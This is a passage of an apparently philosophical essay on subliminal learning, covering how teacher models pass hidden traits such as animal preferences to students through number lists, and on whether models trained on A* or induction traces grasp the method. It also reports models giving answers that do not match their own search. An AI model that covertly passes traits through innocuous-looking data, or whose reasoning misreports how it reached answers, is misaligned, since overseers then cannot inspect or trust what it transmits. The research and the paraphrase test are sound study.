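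Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Their explanation can be put in simplified form. Let d be the small change in the weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's output for some prompt changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Jd. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

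Δw ≈ η JᵀJd

so that

d · Δw ≈ η |Jd|² ≥ 0

Whatever the prompt is about, the student usually moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change and never against it. This is not guaranteed for a student that started from a different model, because its J is different.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the numbers have no meaningful connection to cats. An example of such a connection would be a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If the signal consisted of such associations, adding random noise to the weights should weaken it. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They infer that the signal depends on accidental connections that the teacher and student share.

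Researchers disagree about how strictly this transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models, nearly all of them small. When teacher and student had the same starting model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and training data order, the figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers and a Llama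 student in a few per cent. So a shared starting model isn't necessary, but with number lists it makes a very large difference.

Whether the trait appears can also depend on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with an instruction at the top of the prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned the wolf, its teacher's favourite animal, in up to 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual instruction. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a different model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has only become more likely to mention the animal.

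None of this is testimony, because a sequence such as "378, 232, 489" contains no claim that cats are wonderful for a reader to accept. The process is closer to copying part of the teacher's weights. A trait acquired this way would not be a counterexample to Hlobil's thesis, even if it were an ability to infer.

The same process could contribute to distillation of reasoning, since QwQ, whose traces Li and colleagues altered, belongs to the same Qwen family as their student. It can't fully explain the results, because the student also improved after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which comes from another developer, and the maze traces came from a program with no hidden traits to pass on. An experimenter could test for it by having a third model paraphrase every trace. A good paraphrase keeps the reasoning, and Hadley and Gultepe mention earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the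 hidden signal. The test isn't perfect, because other researchers have passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose.

### Students who follow the recipe

A* is a recipe, like the one Hlobil's students follow before they understand mathematical induction. We can therefore ask whether the maze models resemble those students before or after they understand induction.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that require shorter or longer traces.

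| Length of the A* trace | Mazes solved | Valid traces among the solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A student who had mastered the recipe could apply it to a longer maze, perhaps with a few more mistakes. This model's performance collapsed just outside the range of its training, and half of its remaining successes came after an invalid search. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it learned the style of the algorithm without the mechanism. That may be too harsh, since most of its searches were valid on mazes of familiar length, and language models often do badly on texts longer than those they trained on. But in another of their tests, about 8% of a model's responses contained a valid search and then gave a different path from the one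 the search had found. Hlobil's beginners are ahead of these models, because they can at least follow the recipe and use its result.

Correct final answers are poor evidence of either stage. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model with a distilled version of it on medical questions. On the 784 questions that both got right, 22.1% of the original model's steps contained errors, compared with 37.5% of the distilled version's, excluding steps that were hard to judge. Keeping only responses with correct answers would remove none of these errors.

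To find out whether a model understands induction, an experimenter could change the problem so that the usual recipe gives the wrong result:

- A claim holds for 1, and whenever it holds for n it holds for n + 2. The recipe suggests that it holds for every number, but the argument establishes it only for odd ones.
- A claim holds for 100, and whenever it holds for n it holds for n − 1. The argument now runs downwards and covers 1 to 100.
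- A claim holds for 1, and for every n greater than 1, if it holds for n then it holds for n + 1. This establishes nothing beyond 1, because there is no step from 1 to 2.

Someone who sees that a proof by induction works like a row of falling dominoes can solve all three without having met them, while a student who knows only the steps would have to guess.

Today's strongest models would probably pass this test, but textbooks discuss such cases, so a pass wouldn't show how the models learned to solve them. The experiment needs a model that can't yet solve the altered problems, even given many attempts. Researchers could train one copy on ordinary proofs by induction, a second on the same proofs with their steps shuffled, and a third on the proofs together with an explanation of why induction works. None of the training text would contain the altered problems.

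If only the third copy could solve the new problems, the result would match what Hlobil says about people. If the first copy could solve them too, a model would have learned from stated inferences alone what human students usually need explained. Hlobil could answer that the examples had helped the model work out the step for itself, or that it had learned a longer recipe that happens to cover the new cases. Success on more unusual problems would make a longer recipe less plausible, but no list of problems could rule it out, and a teacher marking students' proofs has the same difficulty.
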